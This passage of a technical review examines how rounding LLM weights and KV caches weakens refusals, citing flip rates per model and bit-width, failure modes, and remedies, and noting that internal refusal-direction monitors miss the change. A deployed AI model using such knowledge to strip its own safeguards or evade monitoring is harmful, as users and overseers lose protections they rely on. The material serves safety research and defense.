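Shi and colleagues also zeroed the first token's input during safety training. With 70% zeroed, the trained model complied with 1.7% of harmful requests, so it learned to refuse without most of this input. With all of it zeroed, compliance rose to 10.5%. Mathematical training also became less effective, with GSM8K accuracy falling from 20% to 15%. The first token's content therefore seems to help the model learn in general, and there is little sign that it is especially important for refusal.

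## Quantizing the KV cache: outlier channels and lost refusals

A model can also lose refusals without any change to its weights. The KV cache of Llama 3.1 8B holds 65,536 numbers for each token, so at 16 bits per number, a context of 100,000 tokens takes about 13 gigabytes. Storing the cache at 4 bits per number cuts this to a little over 3 gigabytes, but the model then computes each new token using keys and values that contain rounding errors. Outliers largely determine the size of these errors, so cache quantization is a good place to look for a link between outliers and refusal.

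### One scale for many numbers

A number stored with *b* bits can take 2ᵇ different values. A simple quantizer spaces them evenly over the range it has to cover:

*step = (largest value − smallest value) / (2ᵇ − 1)*

Suppose two channels share a 4-bit scale, and one ranges from −100 to 100 while the other stays between −1 and 1. The step is 200/15, or about 13.3. Zero is normally one of the available values, so every number in the smaller channel rounds to zero. If the smaller channel had its own scale, its step would be 2/15, or about 0.13, and it would lose very little. At 8 bits, the shared step is about 0.78, which leaves the smaller channel with three distinct values.

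The damage therefore depends on which numbers share a scale:

| Scale | Numbers that share it | What an outlier channel harms | Can one token affect another's rounding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per tensor | All channels of all tokens in a layer | Every other channel | Yes |
| Per token | All channels of one token | Every other channel of that token | No |
| Per group | For example, 64 neighbouring channels of one token | Only channels in its group | No |
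| Per channel | One channel across many tokens | No other channel | Yes |

*KVQuant* (2024) recommends per-channel scales for keys, because values tend to be similar in size within a channel but vary a lot between channels. But a new token's values can fall outside the range of the earlier ones, so the scale may have to change as the text grows.

### Outliers at every token

The outliers in the keys are mostly distinct from the massive activations of the first token. *OScaR* (2026) treats the two as separate kinds of outlier, and *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026) describes the key outliers as staying in a few fixed channels across tokens. *XQuant* (2025) reconstructs the keys from a transformed version of the layer's input and reports the same pattern there, with one channel extremely large at every token.

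In Qwen2.5 models, much of this comes from a learned constant. The model computes each key as

*key = W × hidden state + bias*

and the bias is the same for every token. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found a bias value of 402 in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Llama models have no key bias, so their outlier channels must arise in another way.

Sink tokens, by contrast, tend to have unusually small keys, as Wong and colleagues found in Llama 2 7B Chat. A small key can still increase rounding error when scales are set per channel. If most tokens have values between 90 and 110 in some channel, 4 bits give a step of 1.3. Adding one token with a value of 0 stretches the range to 110 and the step to 7.3. *Accurate KV Cache Quantization with Outlier Tokens Tracing* (2025) tested several ways of choosing which tokens to leave unrounded, and choosing those with the smallest keys gave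 the lowest error in the attention output.

### Smoothing, rotation and protected tokens

Smoothing removes the constant part of each channel. If μ is the average key, the quantizer stores *k* − μ in place of *k*, and the attention score becomes

*q·(k − μ) = q·k − q·μ*

The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax. In the example above, a channel that ranges from 90 to 110 now ranges from −10 to 10, which makes it much easier to store alongside small channels. *BitDecoding-FP4* estimates μ once, from eight prompts. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) reports that the bias accounts for at least 99.7% of the average key's energy in the first layer of several Qwen2-family models, though it doesn't explain which models break down when their caches are rounded.

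Rotation spreads a large value over many channels. A Hadamard matrix adds and subtracts the channels in different combinations and rescales the results. With four channels, it turns (100, 1, −1, 0.5) into (50.25, 48.75, 50.75, 50.25). Rotating the query the same way preserves all dot products. In a head with 128 channels, a lone value of 100 becomes about 8.8 in every channel, so the shared 4-bit step falls from 13.3 to about 1.2.

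However, rotation doesn't always shrink the range. Applying this rotation to (50.25, 48.75, 50.75, 50.25) gives back (100, 1, −1, 0.5), so a key with several large values in certain patterns can end up with a larger outlier. Rotation also doesn't remove a constant bias. *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* (2026) describes how, after rotation, Qwen2.5's bias still dominates the length of each key and leaves only a few quantization levels to represent the token's own content.

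Other methods leave selected numbers unrounded or give them more bits. *Kitty*, by Xia, Wu and colleagues, keeps a small share of sensitive key channels at higher precision. *Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression* (2026) reports a perplexity of 18,079 for Qwen2.5 7B with plain 4-bit rounding. The paper's method reached 109 at best without storing outliers separately, and 9.69 when it did.

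Some methods protect sinks directly. Engineers often keep the first few tokens of the cache at full precision, but this misses later sinks. *KVSink* (Su and Yuan, 2025) instead predicts which tokens will be sinks and protects those, which preserved model quality better. *Prefixing Attention Sinks can Mitigate Activation Outliers for Large Language Model Quantization* (2024) proposes placing sink tokens before the text so that ordinary tokens develop fewer extreme activations. Developers have mostly judged these methods by perplexity, accuracy and speed.

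### Measuring refusals with a rounded cache

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, measured refusals directly. They tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts from five sets. Three sets contain requests that a model should refuse: AdvBench (520 prompts), HarmBench (320) and 63 prompts they wrote themselves. XSTest (450) mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that look unsafe, and IFEval (541) tests whether a model follows formatting instructions.

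They rounded each key and value as the model produced it and left the weights alone. The main tests used per-token scales. A classifier called WildGuard labelled each reply as a refusal or as compliance, and agreed with human judges on 94% of 200 replies. The main measure is

*refusal flip rate = requests refused at full precision but answered after rounding / requests refused at full precision*

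The table shows flip rates on AdvBench for seven of the models. The numbers in brackets show how many times higher perplexity was than at full precision.

| Model | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 90.3% (6,900×) | 80.6% (10,700×) | 80.2% (8,100×) |
| Mistral 7B | 15.2% (1.03×) | 17.1% (1.35×) | 80.2% (27×) |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 5.4% (1.03×) | 20.1% (1.26×) | 83.1% (42×) |
| DeepSeek 7B | 3.7% (1.09×) | 51.6% (9.1×) | 85.5% (13,800×) |
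| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% (1.12×) | 1.7% (4.8×) | 58.1% (254×) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.2% (1.02×) | 0.8% (1.5×) | 91.8% (335×) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.2% (1.10×) | 1.2% (3.6×) | 98.4% (2,700×) |

No single number of bits was safe for every model. Gemma kept nearly all its refusals at 3 bits and lost nearly all of them at 2, while the smaller Qwen model's refusals had already collapsed at 4. Size helped within the Qwen family, where the 72-billion-parameter model's refusals did not collapse until 2 bits.

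### Silent loss or general breakdown?

A drop in refusals matters most when nothing else appears to be wrong, because an operator who monitors only perplexity would miss it. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues draw a similar distinction for quantization in general, between signal degradation, where the model's computations keep their usual pattern but become less precise, and computation collapse, where the computations fail.

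Qwen 2.5 7B is clearly one of the models that collapsed. At 6 bits its perplexity had already risen from 6.5 to 1,803, about 277-fold. (Xu and colleagues call this a 1,803-fold rise, but 1,803 is the perplexity itself.) The share of IFEval prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 69.5% to 16.8%. *Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression* likewise reports that, with plain 4-bit rounding, the base architecture scored at about chance on three multiple-choice tests.

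The refusal labels for such a model mean little. At 4 bits, WildGuard labeled 97.2% of Qwen's replies to harmless XSTest prompts as refusals, but only 10.0% of its replies to harmful AdvBench prompts. The model was probably no longer responding sensibly to either set, since such a complete switch from refusing harmful requests to refusing harmless ones would be odd.

Garbled replies can also hide a loss of refusals. At 3 bits, rounding only Llama's keys flipped 18 refusals, while rounding both keys and values flipped 8. Xu and colleagues looked at 16 prompts that flipped only when the keys alone were rounded. The replies to these prompts were fluent and averaged 1,137 characters with only the keys rounded, but were much less coherent and averaged 76 characters with both rounded. The classifier counted the shorter replies as refusals.

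Mistral 7B is the study's main example of silent loss, but its overall refusal rate on the 520 AdvBench prompts fell only from 63.1% (328 refusals) at full precision to 61.9% (322) at 4 bits. The 15.2% figure overstates the change because it counts only the 50 refusals that became compliance and leaves out the about 44 prompts that must have changed in the other direction.

Flips in both directions suggest that many of Mistral's decisions were close calls that a small disturbance could change. A system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests cut the flip rate to 0.6%, which fits this explanation. The 50 harmful requests that the model newly answered still matter to an operator, but they are weak evidence that rounding specifically damages refusal. Adding random noise of the same size as the rounding error to the cache would show how many flips to expect from any disturbance that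 large.

Yi 1.5 9B at 3 bits is a better example. It lost 96 of its 478 refusals and gained only about 6, so its refusal rate fell from 91.9% to 74.6%, while perplexity rose by 26%. Its false refusals of harmless XSTest prompts stayed at 2.0%. This looks like a real shift towards compliance in a model that still worked, although the rise in perplexity means the damage wasn't entirely hidden.

Perplexity can also rise sharply while refusals of harmful prompts barely change. At 3 bits, Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity was almost five times higher, yet it kept 98% of its AdvBench refusals. It also became less discriminating, refusing 30.4% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 7.6%.

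Xu and colleagues think quantization harms refusal more than perplexity because refusal uses only a small part of a model's internal signal. Suppose the average dimension of a state has a squared size of 1, and the refusal direction has 0.01. If rounding adds equal noise in every direction, the noise is 100 times larger relative to the refusal signal than to the average dimension. Perplexity reflects the whole state, so it may barely change. They estimate that refusal is 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable, but they chose the signal strengths to match the observed gap rather than measuring them, so these numbers are a hypothesis.

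### Per-channel reduction

To find out why models differ, Xu and colleagues rounded the cache of one layer at a time to 3 bits. They call the layer that flipped the most refusals the critical layer. There, they compared one scale for the whole layer with a separate scale for each channel:

*per-channel reduction = 1 − (flip rate with per-channel scales / flip rate with one scale)*

In Mistral's critical layer, for example, quantizing with a single scale flipped 34.2% of refusals on the paper's own prompt set. Per-channel scales lowered that to 7.9%, a relative reduction of 76.9%. The reduction was 54.5% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 100% in Gemma.

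They interpret the result using the arithmetic of rounding error. The average squared error is the step squared, divided by 12, so it grows with the square of the range. If *R* is the range of the whole layer and *R_c* the range of a channel that refusal depends on, separate scales reduce the squared error in those channels by

*1 − (average of R_c²) / R²*

The reduction is 99.99% if those channels have a range of 2 and the layer has a range of 200, but only 9.5% if the channels have ranges of 180 and 200, because the shared scale already fit them well.

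This leads to three proposed failure modes. In "outlier-crushes-safety", refusal depends on small channels that share a quantization scale with large ones, and finer scales should repair most of the damage. In "outlier-as-safety", refusal depends on the outlier channels themselves, so finer scales hardly help and the critical layer has to stay at 16 bits. In "multi-layer dilution", many layers each lose some refusals, so repairing one layer isn't enough. In Yi, for example, 33 of the 48 layers each flipped more than 10% of refusals when rounded alone.

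Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, attribute the collapse to a single property, whether the channels that carry refusal overlap the outliers, but the evidence is more mixed. Their threshold for outlier-as-safety is a reduction below 30%, and none of the eleven models had a reduction below 50%. They therefore did not clearly observe this mode, which remains a theoretical possibility.

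On AdvBench, Qwen 2.5 7B's reduction was 74.2%, higher than Mistral's 64.4%, even though Qwen is supposed to come closest. Rounding only the largest 5% of channels in its critical layer flipped 16.1% of refusals, while rounding all the others flipped 75.1%. Rounding a random 5% flipped none, so the outlier channels matter more than their number suggests, but most of the damage occurred without rounding them.

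Some of the measurements also rest on very few replies. Quantizing Gemma's critical layer flipped about 3 of 56 refusals with one scale and none with separate scales, which counts as a 100% reduction. Xu and colleagues recommend using more prompts when the uncertainty could change the choice of remedy.

### Why rotation helped Gemma and harmed Qwen

Xu and colleagues repeated the AdvBench test with a Hadamard rotation before rounding. At 2 bits, Gemma's flip rate fell from 91.7% to 0%, Mistral's from 80.2% to 47.3% and Llama's from 58.1% to 42.1%. In Qwen 2.5 7B it rose from 80.2% to 92.4%.

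Their explanation is that refusal in Gemma depends on channels with small values, which are rounded more finely when rotation reduces the outliers and shrinks the shared quantization step. In Qwen, refusal depends partly on the outlier channels, and rotation dilutes their signal by spreading it across channels that are all equally exposed to rounding.

However, dilution alone should not cause harm, because rotation loses no information before rounding. In the earlier example, the typical 4-bit error without rotation is about 3.8 in every channel, including the outlier (except where a small channel becomes zero). With rotation, it is about 0.34 after rotating back. Rotation therefore reduces the error in the outlier channel too, as long as it shrinks the range.

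Qwen's key bias is another possible explanation. The bias has several large values, which rotation may leave in an unfavourable pattern, and *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* found that these outliers badly degrade a rotation method with per-token scales. At 4 bits, rotation lowered Qwen's flip rate from 90.3% to 78.6%, which doesn't fit the idea that its refusals depend on leaving outliers intact. At 2 bits, the unrotated model's predictions were already near-random, so the 12-point rise may only reflect a change from one kind of meaningless output to another. Subtracting the bias before rotating would separate the two explanations.

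### Recovering refusals

The recovery protocol takes about 35 minutes on a GPU and requires no retraining. An operator rounds each layer separately to find the critical one, counts how many layers are sensitive, measures per-channel reduction with about 20 prompts, and then picks a remedy. The table gives AdvBench flip rates before and after.

| Model and precision | Remedy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
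| Qwen 2.5 7B, 4 bits | First two layers at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 2 bits | One scale per 64 channels | 91.8% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B, 3 bits | One scale per 64 channels | 51.6% | 7.6% |
| Yi 1.5 9B, 3 bits | One scale per 64 channels | 19.9% | 5.4% |
| Mistral 7B, 4 bits | One scale per 64 channels | 15.2% | 7.3% |
| Phi 3.5 mini, 3 bits | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% |

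These large improvements required little extra memory, except in Phi, where the cache grew by 47%. In OLMo 2 7B, which Xu and colleagues had not used to develop the method, giving each group of 64 channels its own scale reduced the flip rate on 200 prompts from 58% to zero, as the diagnostic predicted.

The remedies work better than the rule for choosing them. For models with a per-channel reduction between 30% and 70%, the rule calls for both finer scales and some layers at 16 bits, but Yi received only the finer scales and Qwen only the 16-bit layers. KIVI, a widely used method with per-channel scales for keys, removed only 22% of DeepSeek's flips at 2 bits, about the same share as in Qwen, even though DeepSeek had one of the highest per-channel reductions, at 87.5%. Keeping more layers at 16 bits can also raise the flip rate. Qwen's rate was 0.6% with its first three layers at 16 bits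 and 5.8% with its first four, so operators need to test the final configuration.

Keeping only Qwen's first layer at 16 bits brought the flip rate down to 5.4%, probably because it repaired the whole model, including its refusals. Errors in the first layer affect everything after it, and the rounded model had lost its general abilities too. Qwen's recovery therefore doesn't show that its first layer stores refusal information either.

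### Eight-bit floating point in production

Xu and colleagues also ran Qwen 2.5 7B in vLLM, a common program for serving models, with its standard 8-bit floating-point cache. Of 99 AdvBench requests the model had refused, it answered 7 when the cache used the more precise of two floating-point formats and 30 when it used the less precise one. With evenly spaced 8-bit rounding, the flip rate on the full set was 0.2%.

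Floating-point formats space their values closely near zero and more widely farther out. The two formats have steps of 0.125 and 0.25 between 1 and 2, and steps of 8 and 16 between 64 and 128. By comparison, evenly spaced 8-bit values over a range of −100 to 100 are 0.78 apart everywhere. Small channels therefore keep most of their precision in floating point even next to an outlier, so a loss of safety information in those channels due to outliers can't easily explain the lost refusals.

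The key bias could explain the lost refusals. If a channel has a constant of 96 and the token's own content changes it by up to 3, rounding in steps of 8 erases the content, because every result rounds to 96. The content is lost within the outlier channel itself, and subtracting the constant before rounding would save it. The result shows that a standard setting can remove many of a model's refusals, but the loss may not be specific to refusal. Qwen's instruction-following had already fallen from 69.5% to 59.9% with evenly spaced 8-bit rounding.

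### Outlier channels and the first token

These results give little evidence that attention sinks are involved. The main tests give each token its own quantization scale, so the first token's values cannot widen the quantization step for any other token. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the critical layer is the first, but massive activations appear only in the fourth and fifth layers, so they cannot cause the large errors in the first-layer keys.

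Xu and colleagues link refusal to outlier channels, not to attention sinks. But their diagnostic tests used a single scale for all tokens in a layer, so the first token could have widened the quantization range. They do not report a test that excluded the first token from the range or kept only that token at full precision.

Rounding errors in the first token's key could still matter. In the earlier example, a sink whose score was 6 higher than those of 100 other tokens received 80% of the attention. If rounding lowers its score by 2, its share falls to 35%, and the other tokens' contribution to the head's output roughly triples. If the first token is always BOS and each token has its own scale, the rounded key would be the same for every request. The error would then be a fixed disturbance to how much heads take from other tokens, not a loss of stored information about harm.

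Some evidence suggests that quantization flips refusals mainly by disrupting attention patterns. At 4 bits, rounding only the keys accounted for at least 76% of the flips in eight of the nine models that Xu and colleagues tested. In Yi at 3 bits, it flipped 92 refusals, compared with 27 for rounding only the values and 96 for rounding both. Rounding a layer's keys changes where its heads attend but not the values they read there, so refusals seem to depend heavily on attention going to the right tokens. However, the tests rounded the keys of all tokens, so they can't show whether the sink's keys matter more than those of the request or the closing template.

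Yi at 3 bits would be a good model for testing whether rounding harms refusal through sinks, because it loses refusals but otherwise still works. Researchers could keep only the sink tokens at full precision, as Su and Yuan do, then protect the same number of tokens in the request or the template instead. If protecting the sinks restored far more refusals, and helped refusal more than general accuracy, that would be direct evidence that the harm comes through sinks.

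## Quantizing the weights: does rounding error weaken refusal?

Chat models on laptops and phones usually have their weights rounded from 16 bits to 4, which makes them roughly four times smaller with little loss of ability. Rounding also changes refusal in some models, making them refuse either more or less, although people tend to assume that a model that keeps its abilities also refuses the same requests. No one appears to have traced either change to attention sinks or massive activations.

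### One fixed error

When a layer multiplies an input *x* by a weight matrix *W*, and rounding adds an error *E* to the matrix, the output becomes

*(W + E)x = Wx + Ex*

Weight quantization rounds the weights only once, so the rounding error *E* is the same for every request, whereas a cache quantizer makes new errors for every token it stores. In weight-only quantization, the activations stay at 16 bits, so a massive activation can't make the rounding of other numbers coarser. It can still amplify errors in the weights that multiply it. If one coordinate of *x* is 1,000 and the rest are about 1, an error of 0.001 in a weight on the large coordinate changes the output about as much as an error of 1 in any other weight.

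The causal-mask argument still holds when the weights are quantized. Rounding can slightly change the constant that later tokens read from a BOS token in first position, but that token contains no information about the request that rounding could remove.

Weights also have milder outliers than activations. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) reports that weights are generally easier to round, and that massive outliers occur almost only in the inputs to down-projection matrices, the last step of each feed-forward block. *ICQuant* (2025) found, in two sample channels of Llama 2 7B, that errors in unusually large weights matter less than errors in ordinary ones. Errors in a handful of weights, however, matter far more.

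### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found between one and six super weights per model, mostly in early down projections. In Llama 2 7B, the super weight connects unit 7890 of the second layer to coordinate 2533, where massive activations occur. The chat version has its super weight in the same place. Yona and colleagues and Mao and colleagues also identified unit 7890.

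Setting the super weight of the original Llama 7B to zero shrank the massive activation by 75%. Average accuracy fell from 70% to 35%, and perplexity rose from 5.7 to 1,211. Zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights lowered accuracy by only about one point. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the massive activation, accuracy recovered to only about 50%, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways. As with deleting massive activations, the damage is too general for us to learn much about refusal from it.

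Size alone doesn't identify a super weight. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the published super weight positions in five models, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all of them. Zeroing weights chosen only for their size in five other models had no measurable effect.

Ordinary rounding rarely destroys a super weight. If a group's scale runs from its smallest weight to its largest, rounding preserves the extreme weight almost exactly, but its neighbours lose precision. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (Ren, Paria and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of damage with a method that compresses weights in blocks of eight. In Llama 2 7B, one column containing a super weight accounted for 0.020 of the 0.067 increase in loss. Keeping four such columns at 16 bits avoids the problem and adds only 0.00003 bits per weight. Yu and colleagues found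 that the popular quantizer AWQ, which scales up weights that multiply large activations before rounding them, enlarges Llama 7B's super weight twelvefold. Both groups measured perplexity and accuracy, not refusal.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

The most careful study of refusal is *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026). Kaya fixed the main tests before collecting the data. The study compares three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies, prompt by prompt. The copies use the default format of a common conversion program, in which each group of 64 neighbouring weights shares a scale.

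In the "forced start" test, the model receives 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and has to continue the reply. The "free start" test uses 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests, and the model writes the whole reply itself. Another language model judges whether each reply does what the prompt asked. The table shows the change in the share of compliant replies, in percentage points.

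| Model | Forced start | Free start |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +6.2 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | −1.6 | +3.8 |

Only the changes of +6.2 and −10.3 percentage points are statistically significant. Qwen2.5 continued 24.2% of the harmful replies, up from 18.0%, and Llama complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%.

Kaya also labelled a sample of the forced-start replies by hand, without knowing which model wrote them. By these labels, Qwen2.5's shift was 19.4 points. Most of the gap between this figure and the judge's probably comes from replies that hit the 128-token limit. Kaya counted a reply as harmful once it had clearly begun to comply, whereas the judge tended to require the harmful content itself. The 95% interval runs from 6.0 to 33.4 and there was only one human annotator, so the direction of the shift is much better established than its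 size.

An 8-bit copy of each model serves as a baseline. These copies predict text as well as the originals, but at most 35% of their forced-start replies matched the original's word for word, and the judge's label changed for 3% to 10% of prompts. Labels changed in both directions, so the overall rate moved by at most 1.2 points. Such two-way changes, which also appear in Xu and colleagues' Mistral results, can therefore occur even when rounding has almost no effect.

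Llama's 4-bit copy also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5%, so it hasn't become better at recognising harm. Kaya had not planned this comparison, however. When Kaya forced the reply to open with "Sure, here is", the drop in compliance disappeared. The rounding therefore seems to affect how Llama opens its reply, which is where Qi and colleagues found that safety training has most of its effect.

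General damage doesn't explain the shifts either. Llama had the largest shift, but its text prediction worsened the least. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, damaged Qwen2.5's predictions more than any other format Kaya analysed, but left its forced-start behaviour almost unchanged (−0.7 points).

### Imitation rounding errors

To test whether the particular rounding error matters or only its size, Kaya computed the real error *E* for every rounded matrix and built 16-bit models with altered versions of it. One model subtracts the error instead of adding it (*W* − *E*). Three have the same errors shuffled within each group of 64 weights, and three have Gaussian noise with the same overall size as the error in each row. The last two have half and twice the real error.

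| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5 3B, forced start | Llama 3.2 3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six shuffled and Gaussian models average +0.4 points in Qwen2.5 and −1.1 in Llama, both close to zero. Reversing the real error reverses the estimated shift, and scaling it changes behaviour almost in proportion. This is what one would expect if each small error pushed the model slightly towards compliance or refusal and the pushes simply added up:

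*shift ≈ sum over all weights of (sensitivity × error)*

Suppose two weights have sensitivities of 3 and −2 and rounding errors of 0.01 and −0.01. Multiplying each error by its weight's sensitivity and adding the products gives 0.05. Reversing the signs of both errors gives −0.05, so the size of the errors doesn't determine which way the model moves.

The result doesn't mean that real rounding is unusually harmful, and six random draws are too few to settle the question. Llama's six random models have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the real copy is less than two standard deviations from their average. Any error of this size might shift refusal in its own direction, and some would shift it considerably. Llama's three shuffled models also average −4.8 points, about half the real shift, so part of the real shift may not depend on the exact pattern of rounding errors.

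### Audits that disagree

Audits of different quantized copies disagree, as we would expect if each copy's error has its own effect. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 versions of six models, including unrounded baselines. In nine versions, a text-quality score stayed within two points of the baseline or improved, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. A tenth version narrowly missed the quality threshold. Seven of the nine were made with AWQ or GPTQ, which both use sample text to choose the rounded weights. The most common 4-bit format of llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, never changed the judged refusal rate by more than 2.7 points.

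The largest losses were in Llama 3.2 1B, where refusals fell by 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ, and the quality score rose by more than 8 points. Rounding is unlikely to have improved the model that much. The score measures how closely a reply resembles a reference text, so a stable score is only limited evidence that the model's abilities are intact. Still, someone who checked only this score would have approved these copies and missed the drop in refusals.

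Kadadekar and Kaya got different results even for the same model and method. In Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ cut refusals by 23 points in Kadadekar's audit but left compliance almost unchanged (+1.0 points) in Kaya's. The audits used different prompts and different AWQ-quantized copies of the model, and either could explain the difference. The audits agree about llama.cpp's format, which produced no significant shift in either model Kaya tested with it.

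*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) applied five quantizers to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found smaller changes in both directions. On one set of harmful prompts, AWQ lowered the rate of harmful answers from 9.7% to 9.0% in Llama 3.1 8B but raised it from 12.7% to 14.0% in Qwen2.5 7B. Losses were larger in Korean and Arabic than in English. *Silent Alarm* (2026) likewise notes that quantization can strengthen or weaken refusal, and that coarser rounding doesn't always have a larger effect.

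### Why internal measurements miss the change

A shift along the refusal direction could be the cause. Kaya measured how far each altered model's hidden states moved along this direction just before the reply. The real 4-bit errors moved Qwen2.5 away from refusal and Llama towards it, as their behaviour would suggest. The mirror images of those errors moved each model the opposite way.

But the state also moved this way when behaviour didn't change significantly. Qwen2.5's state moved by −0.80 in the forced start, where it complied more, and by −1.42 in the free start, where its compliance didn't change significantly. One Gaussian model moved by −0.66 in the forced start without becoming significantly more compliant. In Llama, doubling the error caused the largest drop in compliance but moved the state away from refusal. A monitor that relied on this measurement would have raised false alarms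 in Qwen2.5 and given a misleading result for the most affected version of Llama.

Kadadekar tried four internal measurements on 17 full-precision, AWQ and GPTQ models, and none reliably separated the dangerous copies from the others. In every copy, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original model's. Changes in the model's uncertainty about its first token, and in its confidence more generally, didn't reliably identify the dangerous copies either. Neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was also true in copies that still refused.

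A refusal direction can stay nearly the same after rounding while the model's behaviour changes, because the direction indicates only where refusal information lies, not how much of it a given prompt produces. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, found a similar pattern for directions that control sentiment and reply length. In four models with rounded weights, these directions had cosine similarities of 0.945 to 0.998 with the originals. But in one of the 4-bit models, Mistral 7B, accuracy on school-level arithmetic fell from 54.5% to 36.5% before any steering.

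### Could outliers still be the cause?

Kaya's results count against the simplest explanation based on outliers, which is that large values make rounding coarse and coarse rounding drowns out a weak refusal signal. A shuffled model keeps the same errors within each group of 64 weights, so a group with coarse rounding because of an outlier still has large errors. Yet in Qwen2.5, the shuffled models averaged only +0.6 points. In Llama, the real error made the model refuse more, when drowning out the signal should have made it refuse less.

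A massive activation could still amplify the rounding errors in the weights that multiply it. At the first token, this would add a nearly fixed vector that reverses when the errors change sign and grows as they get larger. Kaya's results fit this explanation, but they also fit the combined effect of millions of small errors unrelated to outliers. The experiment altered the errors in all the rounded matrices at once, so it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

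Some of Kaya's other copies offer indirect evidence. One recipe stores certain down projections at 6 bits, including those in the first eighth of the layers, where super weights often occur. This makes their rounding steps about a quarter as large, yet Qwen2.5's shift was +8.0 points, slightly more than with the default format. AWQ, which gives extra protection to weights that multiply large activations, removed Llama's shift but left Qwen2.5's at +4.8. llama.cpp's format also removed Llama's shift without using any activation data, so the AWQ result for Llama doesn't clearly support a role for outliers.

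Outliers can make a model unusable when activations are rounded as well as weights. Al Hakim and colleagues tried SmoothQuant, which stores both at 8 bits, on Gemma 7B. The quantized model gave only invalid or irrelevant replies, which they attribute to activation spikes in its gated feed-forward blocks. Their safety tests counted all of these replies as failures, but the model had broken down generally rather than specifically lost its ability to refuse.

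The same audit also tested LLM.int8(), a quantizer that *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) describes as keeping outlier coordinates at higher precision. On English harmful prompts from one test set, the share of safe replies stayed within about one point of the original in all three models. It also stayed within about one point with an 8-bit floating-point format, so the result gives no reason to credit LLM.int8()'s handling of outliers for the stability.

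No published study appears to protect only massive activations or sink tokens from rounding error and then measure refusal. Llama 3.2 3B would be a good model for such a test because its 4-bit copy still works but shows a large shift in compliance. Researchers could run the original model on the BOS token alone, store the resulting keys and values, and use them in the 4-bit copy in place of its own. If compliance with the jailbreak prompts returned from 34.8% to around 45%, the shift would depend on the sink's constant keys and values. Restoring the keys and values of another fixed template token instead would show whether the effect was specific to the sink. A separate test could restore only the super weights to 16 bits and, as a control, restore the same number of random weights from the same matrices.

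### Quantizers designed to preserve safety

Several methods try to preserve safe behaviour during quantization, and none of them selects weights by the size of outliers. Al Hakim and colleagues score each weight by its effect on the loss on safety and fairness data, minus its effect on general text. They keep the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and round the rest to 4 bits with AWQ. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of harmful answers was 7.3% with this method, compared with 9.0% for plain AWQ and 9.7% for the original model.

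That copy averages 11.2 bits per weight, so it gives up most of the memory savings. Its gains are also too large for a method that only preserves what the original had. The share of safe replies in Arabic was 32% in the original, 25% with AWQ and 89% with protection. Something else must contribute, perhaps a remaining rounding error that happens to make refusal more likely. Keeping only 20% of the weights at 16 bits lowered the rate of harmful answers in English slightly further, to 6.7%, which also doesn't fit the idea that the method works by protecting the weights that matter most for safety.

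Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, round both weights and activations to 4 bits. Before rounding, they learn a transformation of the weights and activations that keeps the model's predictions close to those of the chat model and pushes them away from those of the base model:

*loss = distance from the chat model − 0.75 × distance from the base model*

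Each distance covers only 500 words of the vocabulary. The first uses the words to which the chat model gives the highest probability, and the second uses those on which the two models differ most. Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.1% on SafetyBench, compared with 57.5% for the best existing method and 62.6% for the original. The gains were smaller in Llama 2 7B (0.8 points) and Qwen2 7B (0.3 points). SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions, so it tests whether a model picks the safe answer, not whether it refuses a harmful request.

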